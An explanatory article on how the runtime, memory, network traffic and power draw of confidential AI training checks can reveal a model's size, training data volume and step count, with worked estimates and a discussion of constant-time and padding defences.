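# What the runtime, memory, power and network use of confidential AI training checks reveal, and what it costs to hide them

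## What a confidential training check computes, and who can observe it

In a confidential training check, an AI developer shows an outside party that a training run followed agreed rules, without handing over the model, the training data or the code. A government might require such checks of companies on its territory, and two rival states might use them to confirm that each is keeping an agreement on AI. The check is itself a computation, often a large one, and its running time, memory use, power draw and network traffic make up its resource footprint. Someone who can measure the footprint may be able to infer facts the developer wanted to keep secret, such as the size of the model, the amount of training data or the number of training steps. Security researchers call such a measurable by-product a side channel.

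The literature on confidential training checks borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover is the developer or state whose training run is being checked and whose secrets could be exposed. The verifier is the party that wants to confirm the prover's claims. A verification job is any computation on the prover's secret records that ends in an agreed, limited result, such as pass or fail.

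### A check from start to finish

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of such a check in enough detail to follow step by step. Training a neural network means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, over many small steps, each using one batch of data. During the run, the prover saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. These usually include the optimizer's stored values, which the training program needs to resume from that point. The prover also keeps the batches in the order they were used, the random seed and the run's settings (the hyperparameters).

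The verifier receives only hashes of these records, which are short fingerprints that a standard function computes from each one. A hash reveals practically nothing about its record, but if the prover later swaps in a different record, the hash will not match. The verifier then chooses a stretch of training to examine, and the prover brings the records for that stretch to a cluster of machines that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The cluster hashes the records and checks the results against the verifier's hashes. It then loads the checkpoint from the start of the stretch and repeats the recorded steps on the recorded batches, which is called re-execution. Finally, it compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones, allowing a small difference because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and outputs "passed" or "failed".

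Rerunning all of training would take as much compute as the original run, so Shavit's verifier checks only a sample. The prover has to commit to its records before it learns which stretches the verifier will pick, so any false record risks being caught. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026. With p at 1 percent, 100 checks succeed 63 percent of the time and 300 checks succeed 95 percent of the time. Cankaya estimates that verification becomes statistically useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. An outside observer could therefore see hundreds to thousands of footprints from the same prover.

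Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, have since built and measured a similar protocol for organisations that outsource the further training of open models. The company doing the training commits to its records first, and a committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals. Keeping records every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut storage and transmission 1,996-fold on a Qwen3 model, and the protocol required 14.3 percent more computation than unverified training. The interval also determines how many steps each rerun repeats. In OVIG, the starting model, data and settings are public, and the protocol doesn't keep data private during disputes, so observers could learn little from a rerun's footprint, which becomes a problem only when the records are secret.

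A job on secret records can run in an evaluation environment, an isolated, guarded set of machines that handles the prover's records in plaintext. Shavit's trusted cluster is one example. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a similar outline, with retrofitted devices in the data centre and a verification cluster whose output is tightly limited.

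The alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a chip that encrypts its memory. It can prove which code it runs through an attestation, a signed report containing a hash of the loaded software. TEEs are not ready for the largest models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the technique one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully support TEEs across the central processor and the graphics chips that do the training. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* says current implementations are typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes.

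### Four kinds of verification job

Re-execution checks whether training happened as declared. The machines must hold the weights and optimizer state and run full training steps, so the load rises with model size, batch size and the number of steps re-run.

Other rules concern the data. One of Shavit's examples is whether a language model's training text contains code for cybersecurity exploits. A program can check this by reading the data and computing statistics, possibly without ever loading the model. Scanning the whole data set takes longer for larger sets, so the running time can reveal information about the set's size. Checking a random sample of agreed size, drawn along the lines Shavit suggests, should take about the same time however large the set is. If statistics are not enough, a language model can read the data. Cankaya describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which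 an AI auditor reads private files and may return only true, false, unsure or error.

A verifier may also want to know what the model can do, in which case the job runs tests on a checkpoint. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. It tests a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks inside a privacy-preserving environment, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons as partners. Both the weights and the questions are secret, so the footprint depends on two parties' secrets.

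A zero-knowledge proof is data that convinces a verifier that a statement is true, for instance that a committed model produced a given output, and reveals nothing else. The prover generates it on its own machines, so none of the verifier's devices handle the plaintext. Generating the proof takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 graphics chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Proving facts about training takes even more. For proofs that a training run applied differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect individual records, Ge and colleagues report overheads that can exceed 1,000-fold even at 10 million parameters. Standard proof systems hide the model's weights, however, but not its architecture. A newer construction for convolutional networks hides the architecture too,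 but still reveals the model's approximate scale.

### What published proposals promise

Shavit's appendix on confidential verification ends by claiming that the prover has disclosed no sensitive information to the verifier, "including training data, model weights, or hyperparameters". The protocol supports this claim for the contents of messages, since the verifier sees hashes, perhaps the distances between pairs of checkpoints, and the verdict. But the prover also reports a sequence of hashes of training data points, and anyone who holds the list can count its entries unless the prover groups or pads them. Shavit does not discuss the job's runtime, memory, power or network use as a possible leak. Shavit requires a cluster that cannot communicate and keeps nothing, and mentions side channels only as a way for an attacker to steal a chip's encryption keys and forge its logs.

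*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the check into the training hardware. The device, called flexHEG, is a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and an auxiliary processor that can monitor what goes in and out of the chip and sign claims about it. The verifier might learn that a model took less than X FLOP to train (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training computation) without learning the exact figure. Encryption protects the data that leaves the device, and the enclosure protects the chips from "snooping or interference". Whether the enclosure also protects against a meter on the power cable would depend on its design. This matters because running time and energy use bear directly on the exact operation count, which the verifier is not supposed to learn.

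*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access and above all theft. The definition doesn't name model size or step count, though the word "especially" leaves room for them. The plan uses power measurements as evidence, although such measurements might expose a secret during a verification job. One of its six layers of verification uses meters and other sensors in AI data centres to estimate the total computation, so that the verifier can check whether the declared work adds up to it.

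By 2026, designers of such systems were paying more attention to leaks of this kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that removes timing side channels from a data centre's traffic. In the working paper, Cankaya warns that when a result appears can reveal information, and that even fewer than ten bits (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) can matter when the verifier's own programmable machines work on the prover's weights. Cankaya leaves open how to supply those machines with power securely.

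### Who could be watching

In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier is a government and all its domestic companies, working together to steal the prover's secrets. A cloud operator or power company in the verifier's country then counts as part of the verifier, so every position from which someone could take a measurement is worth listing.

| Observer | What the observer can measure | What stands in the way |
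|---|---|---|
| Verifier, outside the room | Time from challenge to verdict; number and size of messages; failed or repeated jobs | No access to plaintext; the prover can delay or batch the output |
| Verifier's own devices, inside the room | Exact duration, memory use and traffic, along with the plaintext itself | The devices need a way to get information out |
| Operator of a shared or third-party site | Power per rack, heat, sound, radio emissions, network volume, number of machines in use; with a TEE, patterns of memory access | Encryption hides the contents |
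| Other tenants on the same machines | Power and performance counters that software can read; delays on shared hardware | The tenant must share hardware with the job |
| Power supplier | Total power over time | Other loads on the same feed |

The verifier's devices inside the room can learn the secrets without a side channel, but they have no direct way to send them out. A dishonest device could still leak them by varying the timing of its answers or by failing on purpose, and each deliberate fault can leak one bit.

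*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a site operator, such as a cloud provider, cannot recover the plaintext by physically inspecting a TEE's memory or disk, because the keys stay in dedicated hardware and no software can read them out. However, the pattern of memory accesses remains visible, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The operator also knows how many machines the customer occupied and for how long.

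An observer with instruments near the machines can learn more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a power meter, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera, and cites earlier experiments in which observers recovered model architectures and settings from a graphics chip's magnetic emissions and from traffic on the memory bus. A program running on the same machine as the target has recovered the same details from power counters and timing. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a passive meter off the chip that measures only electricity can detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference (the ordinary running of a finished model), and over a long run the test catches most such cases within a day.

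### Whose building, and whose program

Which of these observers matter depends on where the evaluation environment is. In Cankaya's main design it is in the prover's own data centre, where the host already knows the secrets and learns nothing new by metering the job. The remaining possible sources of leakage are the verifier's devices inside the room and the timing of whatever leaves it. An electricity company would see the environment's load, perhaps three racks, only as part of the whole data centre's.

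At a neutral facility of the kind Shavit proposed, under a third party or joint oversight, the host becomes an observer with access to every cable, and the site's power meter may record little besides verification jobs. Shared sites still have an advantage, because each additional evaluation facility is another place where information could escape, and a few sites are easier to guard than many.

Wherever the job runs, its footprint is unusually easy to interpret because both parties have inspected the verification program beforehand, whereas an ordinary eavesdropper on a data centre has to guess which program is running. Without that inspection, the verifier would have no reason to believe the program's verdict and the prover would have no reason to expose data to it. In the arrangement that *Double Blind Evals* describes, each participant compares the attestation with the software it expects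 before releasing anything. Inspection can rule out a program designed to leak secrets, but a program with no such design will still run longer on a bigger model. Only the inputs remain unknown: the checkpoint, the data and, for re-execution, the prover's own training code and settings. An observer can therefore compare the footprint with that of the same program on inputs of known size.

Kimpson and colleagues give some idea of how much such knowledge helps, although they study a prover who hides extra work rather than a leak from a verification job. An operator can change how much energy each operation uses by switching number formats or voltages, so one power trace can fit many workloads. On A100 chips, a verifier with only the trace could not rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. That limit fell to 0.059 times under the tightest restrictions,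 with the verifier able to rerun the declared work at the observed operating conditions. A verification job on agreed software and hardware is probably closer to the second figure, but this is an inference from their result, and the prover's secret training code leaves more uncertainty than their most restricted case.

Very little published work focuses on the footprint of verification jobs, so the possible responses draw on neighbouring fields and have no established groups of supporters. One is to make every verification job look the same by adding dummy work, data or waiting time until each job fills a single footprint fixed in advance. A policy with less overhead would disclose which of several agreed size classes a job belongs to, and would count in bits whatever else an observer could learn. It may also be possible to leave the job as it is and keep observers from measuring it, through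 shielding, guarded rooms and control over the timing of results. The opposing view is that the verifier should continue to see time, power and traffic because they are evidence of what the machines actually did.

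## How the four measurements reveal model size, data and training steps

Running time, memory use, power draw and network traffic all grow with the size of the model, the amount of data or both. Engineers plan training runs with a handful of formulas that connect these quantities, and an observer can use the same formulas to estimate model size and the amount of data from the measurements. The formulas apply most clearly to re-execution because it repeats ordinary training steps.

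### Running time

Nearly all the work in training a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, consists of multiplying data by weights. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (a parameter is any number that training adjusts, in practice a weight). The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four more operations. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Suppose the job runs on G chips, each with a peak speed of F operations per second, and the program achieves a fraction u of that peak (the utilisation). Then the running time in seconds is

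t = 6ND / (GFu)

Shavit uses this kind of conversion to express training compute as chip time. Training Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, took 5.76 × 10^23 operations, which would take about 6,670 days on one H100 chip running at a full 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, it would take two and a half times as long.

Dividing the number of operations by 6N, where N is the number of parameters, gives the number of training tokens. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. That works out to 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported. The match is weak evidence for the formula, since Meta may well have used it to count the operations.

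A job that only tests a finished model runs the forward pass alone, so the factor of 6 becomes 2. Utilisation then depends heavily on whether the model is reading or writing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving what a language model computed, reports timings for a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. The model took 1.30 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and then 37.4 milliseconds to write each token, over 100 times as long per token. To estimate a model's size from the duration of a test, an observer would need to know roughly how much text the model reads and how much it writes.

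### Memory and network traffic

Memory use depends on what the training program keeps for each parameter. The usual optimizer, Adam, maintains two running averages per parameter. Most large runs also use mixed precision, in which the chips calculate with 16-bit numbers while a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights absorbs the small updates. That makes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient (the result of the backward pass), 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each running average, or 16 bytes in all. The total memory is

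M = 16N + A

where A stands for the activations, the intermediate results that the program holds until the backward pass needs them. Activations grow with the number of tokens in progress, the number of layers and the width of each layer. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a program that keeps one 16-bit vector per layer and recomputes everything else needs 1.3 megabytes per token, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens adds 5.4 GB.

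Before re-execution starts, the prover has to load a checkpoint into the evaluation environment. The checkpoint can leave out the gradients and the 16-bit weights, which the program recreates, so it holds about 12 bytes per parameter. An observer who sees how many bytes are transferred can divide by 12 to estimate the number of parameters, N.

The right divisor for converting file size to parameter count depends on what the file contains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a snapshot of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, with 16-bit weights and no optimizer state, at about 810 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state is almost the same size, at 840 GB. Anyone who has inspected the verification program knows which kind of file it loads and whether it also loads a second checkpoint to compare with the result, as Shavit's protocol does.

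In plain data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the chips average their gradients over the network. The standard method passes the gradients around a ring of chips twice, once to add them up and once to distribute the sums. For a model with N parameters, 16-bit gradients occupy 2N bytes, so each of the G chips sends 4N(G − 1)/G bytes per step, or about 4N when G is large. This volume doesn't depend on the batch size, so an observer can calculate N from it without knowing anything about the data.

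However, few large models can run this way. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and at 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 5 billion parameters fills it before any activations are stored. Larger models need sharding, which spreads the weights, gradients and optimizer state across chips. Each chip must then fetch the weights it lacks, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, which raises traffic to at least 6N bytes per chip per step. Traffic rises further if the program splits the batch into pieces and fetches the weights again for each one. In some arrangements, most of the traffic stays on the fast links inside a server, where a network tap between servers can't measure it.

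### Power

Kimpson and colleagues model a machine's power as the rate of operations times the energy per operation, plus an overhead that the machine draws regardless of the work. Added up over a re-execution job, this gives

E = 6NDe + P₀t

where E is the total energy, e the energy per operation and P₀ the overhead power. On an A100, an older chip, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 16-bit arithmetic, with most of the difference due to the values of the numbers multiplied. Across number formats the range was 0.79 to 19.5. So total energy alone fixes the amount of work to within a factor of two if the observer knows the format, and to within a factor of about 25 otherwise.

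The average power level reveals much less about the model. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares training jobs on servers with eight H100s each. Training a 13-billion-parameter model drew 7.79 kilowatts per server, and training a 175-billion-parameter model drew 7.67. Fine-tuning one 70-billion-parameter model drew from 5.91 to 7.73 kilowatts per server, depending on the number of servers. A busy server draws about the same power whatever it is training, so a job's energy depends mostly on its duration. Newkirk and colleagues estimated energy by multiplying the duration by a power level predicted from the operation count. Their estimates came within 11 percent of the measured energy on average, and within about 5 percent on four workloads that they had not used to fit the power model.

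The timing of the changes in power is more useful, because power rises and falls in a regular pattern during training. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model each step as a high-power phase, in which the chips calculate, and a low-power phase, in which they mostly wait for data from one another. All the chips change phase together because none can start the next step until the gradients have arrived. Newkirk and colleagues analysed recordings from eight servers, in which power dropped on all eight at once at regular intervals. Large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a step, according to *EasyRider* (2026). An observer who counts the drops gets K, the number of steps.

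### One job, forwards and backwards

Suppose a verifier asks for a rerun of 100 training steps of a 70-billion-parameter model, with 4 million tokens in each step, on 64 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. D is 400 million tokens, so 6ND is 1.7 × 10^20 operations. F is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the H100's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, so the job takes 6,640 seconds, or about 1.8 hours. The model and its optimizer state occupy 1.12 TB of the chips' combined 5.12 TB of memory. If the eight servers draw 7.7 kilowatts each, the job uses about 114 kilowatt-hours.

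An observer who starts from the measurements can recover the inputs as follows.

| Measurement | Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint transfer | 840 GB | N = transfer / 12 bytes | 70 billion parameters |
| Running time | 1.8 hours | D = tGFu / (6N) | 400 million tokens |
| Drops in power | 100, about 66 seconds apart | K = number of drops | 100 steps |
| Running time and drops together | | D / K | 4 million tokens per step |
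| Memory | 1.12 TB plus activations | N is at most M / 16 bytes | Check on N |
| Energy | 114 kWh | 6ND = (E − P₀t) / e | Check on the product of N and D |

The estimate has to start with the network transfer, because running time alone gives only the product of the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D). A 1.8-hour job could be training 70 billion parameters on 400 million tokens or 7 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens. A verifier outside the room who knows only the time from challenge to verdict can work out only the product, but the operator of a shared site can separate N and D using a network counter and a power meter.

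The verifier may already know the number of steps because it chose the stretch. In that case the drops add little information, but dividing D by the number of steps still gives the batch size, which the developer may want to keep secret.

The drops in the example are also unusually easy to count because each step is long. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a training step takes about a second, which is typical of a large run. A cluster of 4,096 chips would finish the example's 4-million-token step in about that time. On 64 chips the same step takes about a minute, so a meter that took one reading every few seconds would be fast enough to count the drops.

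### From sampled checks to the whole run

A real audit would consist of many such jobs. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the agreement requires the verifier to rerun a random 1 percent of the training. The verifier would rerun 375 stretches of 100 steps, which would take about 690 hours on the same 64 chips. The observer calculates from the total time that the reruns covered 150 billion tokens, then multiplies by 100 to get the 15 trillion tokens of the whole run. The observer can then use 6ND to calculate the run's total computation, 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

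The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of around 10^25 operations of total computation for models with systemic risk, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note. If the verifier is entitled to know only that a run stayed below such a threshold, as in the flexHEG proposal, the checking time would also reveal how far below it stayed.

The reruns reveal the run's length here because the verifier checks a fixed percentage of the run. By Cankaya's detection formula, a fixed number of random checks works equally well on long and short runs if the same fraction of records is false. If the verifier always made 300 checks of 100 steps each, the reruns in this example would take about 550 hours regardless of the run's length. The number of hashes the prover committed to could still reveal the length.

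### What blurs the estimate

In the example, the observer knew the utilisation exactly. If the observer knew only that it was between 30 and 50 percent, the estimate of D would range from 300 to 500 million tokens and the estimated batch size from 3 to 5 million. Repeating the job 375 times would average out random delays, but a wrong assumption about utilisation would skew every estimate in the same direction. An observer who assumed 50 percent would estimate almost 19 trillion tokens for the whole run.

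Outside knowledge can narrow the range again. For example, developers often choose powers of two for batch sizes, and only one (4,194,304) lies between 3 and 5 million. Calibrating the program on a model of known size would give the utilisation directly, though less reliably for re-execution, where the training code is secret. Re-execution may also run slower than the original training if the check requires bit-identical results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

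The factor of 6 is an approximation. To save memory, many programs discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which amounts to a second forward pass and raises the factor to about 8. The formula that Newkirk and colleagues use to count operations includes this larger factor. It also increases the count by a fraction S/(6H) to account for attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, where S is the number of tokens in a sequence and H is the layer width. At a width of 8,192, this correction adds 8 percent for sequences of 4,096 tokens and 267 percent for sequences of 131,072. An observer who doesn't know that a run used very long sequences would badly overestimate the amount of data.

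Memory readings depend on where the program stores its data. Some programs offload the optimizer state to the server's main memory, which leaves only the 16-bit weights and gradients on the chips, at 4 bytes per parameter. An observer who measured only the chips and divided by 16 bytes per parameter would mistake a 70-billion-parameter model for one with 17.5 billion. With sharding, the observer has to multiply a reading from one chip by the number of shards. If a program reserves all of a chip's memory at the start, the reading shows only the chip's capacity.

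Quantisation, which means storing or processing numbers with fewer bits, changes several constants. If Adam's two running averages take one byte each instead of four, the checkpoint shrinks from 12 to 6 bytes per parameter, and a 70-billion-parameter model looks like a 35-billion-parameter one. An A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. But the prover can't easily switch formats for the check alone, because the rerun has to reproduce the original numbers. Its format is therefore unknown but stays the same from one job to the next.

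Steps are hard to count from the power trace because power also drops when the chips wait for a checkpoint, a job restarts or communication stalls. *EasyRider* describes such events as occurring every few minutes, often unpredictably. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) mentions faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 per second, inside the high-power phase. On a small cluster, power may also fluctuate at intermediate rates. Each of the 64 chips in the example processes 62,500 tokens per step, or about 15 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the chips pause to exchange weights after every sequence, an observer who mistakes each pause for the end of a step would count 1,500 steps instead of 100.

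The interval between drops isn't constant either. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites changes in speed of 1 to 2 percent over a day as the temperature varies, and of tens of percent, lasting seconds to hours, when hardware degrades. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) notes that power-smoothing equipment rounds off the edges of each drop.

Most of these errors come from what the observer doesn't know about the program. Random variation can be tiny. When Solberg ran one proof three times on the same machine, it took 92.47, 92.44 and 92.47 seconds. Replacing random text with Wikipedia articles changed the time by about 0.2 seconds, so the duration depended on the size of the job and hardly at all on its contents. Some runs varied more. The first proof after each start of the program took about 103 seconds, and in another configuration three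 runs took 462, 482 and 512 seconds for reasons Solberg did not find. Still, an observer who has calibrated the program on known inputs could often detect small differences in size.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. All of the parameters have to be in memory and in the checkpoint, but only those used for a token, called active parameters, add to the computation. N therefore means total parameters in the formulas for memory and transfer, and active parameters in the formula for running time.

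Checkpoint size and runtime together can reveal how sparse a model is. With full optimizer state, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up 12 TB. Re-executing 400 million tokens on 256 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would take 6.6 hours if the model used every parameter, and 13 minutes if it used 32 billion. An observer who saw a 12 TB transfer followed by a 13-minute job could work out that about 3 percent of the model is active at a time. A developer might well want to hide this, because sparsity is an important design choice.

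The observer must know D from another source to draw this conclusion, since running time gives only the product of active parameters and tokens. The agreement may fix the length of the stretch. Otherwise, the observer could infer D from the size of the training data. At 4 bytes per token, 400 million tokens occupy 1.6 GB, which is easy to measure if the data arrives separately from the checkpoint.

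Utilisation is also harder to guess for these models. They can spend more than half of each step communicating, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. In a more extreme case, Solberg's software took 201 milliseconds to write each token with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, but 38 milliseconds with Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. The sparse model was slower because the software ran its experts with a method poorly suited to single tokens. Anyone who estimated active parameters from those times would have concluded that the sparse model had more. For Kimi K2, the gap is wide enough that part of it would remain despite such errors. Even at 10 percent utilisation, the job would take 51 minutes instead of 6.6 hours. A model that used half of its parameters would be much harder to tell from a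 dense one.

### Proving time as a signal of scale

When the prover answers with a zero-knowledge proof, an outsider may see only the proof's size and how long it takes to arrive. These reveal little in standard systems, which don't hide the architecture anyway. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that keeps the architecture private, and in that design the proving time could reveal something about it.

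Cankaya cites an 803-second proof for a 13-billion-parameter model from zkLLM, a 2024 system. Solberg converts this time to 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token, and adds that zkLLM needs another 986 seconds, once per model, to commit to the weights. Newer systems are far faster. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of the 32.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, and takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token across several workloads, partly because of better hardware. Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it suits only models whose weights are public. Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights, takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token on an H100.

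All this progress has changed the constant, but larger models still take longer to prove. If c is the time per parameter and token for a given prover and chip, and T is the number of tokens, then the proving time is roughly

t = cNT

An observer who knows c and T can solve for N, but only roughly, because the compute attention needs grows with the square of the sequence length. Sable takes 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens.

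In some proof systems, the time taken reveals model size more precisely at one stage than at another. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, measured the main operations of a proof that a trained model reaches a stated score on sequences chosen by the auditor. Proving time rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds while the number of parameters grew 104-fold, or roughly as the 0.46th power of model size. A 10 percent error in the time would therefore become an error of about 23 percent in the estimated size. But committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, almost exactly in proportion to model size. This stage would take around half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model, and anyone who could time it could estimate the size to within about 7 percent. In this particular system, the auditor already knows the architecture, so the timing would not reveal a secret.

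Memory use reveals little about a model's total size in Sable, which processes the model layer by layer. Peak memory on the graphics chip depends on the largest layer and the amount of text, so a proof covering four layers needs as much as one covering all 64. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system in which part of the proving time also stays constant as models get wider. Its proofs for one type of sub-network take about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, because the program reserves the same number of rows for every width and smaller models leave some empty. Proofs for attention still take longer in wider models.

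The proof time of a mixture-of-experts model corresponds to a size between its total and active parameter counts. In Sable, a proof for one 4,096-token sequence takes 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 121.8 seconds for the dense Qwen3-32B. The mixture-of-experts model uses about a tenth as many parameters per token but takes only 30 percent less time, because the proof has to cover the commitment to all the weights and the attention layers don't shrink with the number of active experts. Timing proofs for different numbers of sequences would help an observer separate the total size from the active size. Four sequences take 181.9 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and fitting a straight line to its two timings gives a fixed time of about 52 seconds, regardless of the number of sequences. The same calculation gives 39 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, which has a longer total time.

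Proving time can reveal the number of training steps if the proof covers the training itself. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Proving one step takes 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 100 steps of the larger model would take about seven hours on one chip, and 200 steps would take twice as long. In zkLLMPoT, the proof covers only the finished model, so the proving time of 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters would be the same after any number of steps.

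## The view that every verification job should look the same

The most direct way to keep an observer from estimating a model's size is to make every verification job use the same runtime, memory, power and network traffic. An observer would then see the same measurements for a 7-billion-parameter model as for a 70-billion-parameter one. With only one possible outcome, the leakage would be log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

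If a job's footprint doesn't depend on the secrets, it doesn't matter who measures it or how they analyse it later. A prover who relies on shielding has to anticipate every instrument and every person near the machines, and an observer who records a power trace today may find a better way to analyse it in ten years. The parties can also test whether the footprint stays the same before anyone brings in a secret, by running the program on models of very different sizes and comparing the measurements.

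The idea that every verification job should look the same comes from cryptographic engineering, where programmers have tried for thirty years to make code behave the same way for every secret key. No published design appears to apply it in full to confidential training checks.

### Timing attacks and constant-time code

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker could work out an entire secret key from running times. Systems such as RSA raise a number to a secret power. A simple program does this by going through the exponent's binary digits, with an extra multiplication for each 1. An attacker who knows the inputs can calculate how long the first few steps should take under each guess about the next digit, and subtract that from the measured times. The remaining times vary less from one input to the next if the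 guess was correct, and more if it was wrong. The attacker then moves on to the following digit. In a test on a 120-megahertz Pentium, with 250 timings per guess, the correct guess gave the smaller variation in 88.5 percent of 2,450 comparisons.

Programmers call code that resists such attacks "constant-time". The chip designer Arm (2020) gives three rules for writing it. The first forbids branches that depend on secret data, such as skipping a multiplication when a digit is 0.

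The second rule forbids memory accesses that depend on secret data. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and other programs on the machine can often find out which parts of the cache a program has used. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* gives the example of the AES cipher, which looks up bytes in a table spanning four cache lines. Anyone who sees which line the program reads learns 2 bits about a secret key.

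The third rule forbids instructions whose duration depends on the numbers they process. Division takes a variable time on typical processors, and multiplication does on some, according to *I'm writing software. What can I do to protect against timing attacks?*

The name "constant-time" is misleading because such code can take longer on some inputs than on others, as Pornin (2025) points out in *Constant-Time Code*. The code only has to keep secrets from affecting how long it takes. *Constant-time programming*, part of the documentation for the Jasmin programming language, defines this precisely by comparing two runs with the same public inputs but different secret ones. Both runs must take the same branches and access the same memory addresses.

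Cryptographers usually treat the length of an input as public. Pornin's main example copies an array without hiding its length. Intel describes a password comparison that no longer reveals individual letters but still reveals the password's length, unless the caller pads both passwords to the same size. In a training check, however, the lengths are secret, since they give the number of parameters, tokens and steps. The three rules can protect the contents of the weights and the data, but only padding can hide their size.

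Kocher preferred a defence with less overhead called blinding, in which the program multiplies the input by a secret random number and corrects the result afterwards, so that the attacker can't simulate the calculation. Blinding doesn't hide a model's size, since a scrambled model with 70 billion parameters still has 70 billion parameters to process.

Random delays don't help much either. Kocher calculated that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, and an audit gives an observer many measurements. Suppose the prover adds a random delay, with a standard deviation of one hour, to each of the 375 reruns in the earlier example. An observer who knows the average delay can average the run times and subtract it. The remaining error would be about 3 minutes, or 3 percent of a 1.8-hour job.

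### How far training already follows the rules

A dense transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token, comes close to following the rules without special effort. Each training step multiplies matrices of fixed dimensions in a fixed order, applies the same functions to every entry and updates every weight. Changing the training text changes the values in these calculations but not the list of operations, so the values are relatively easy to hide. The number of layers, layer width, batch size and sequence length, which engineers call shapes, are hard to hide because changing them changes the list.

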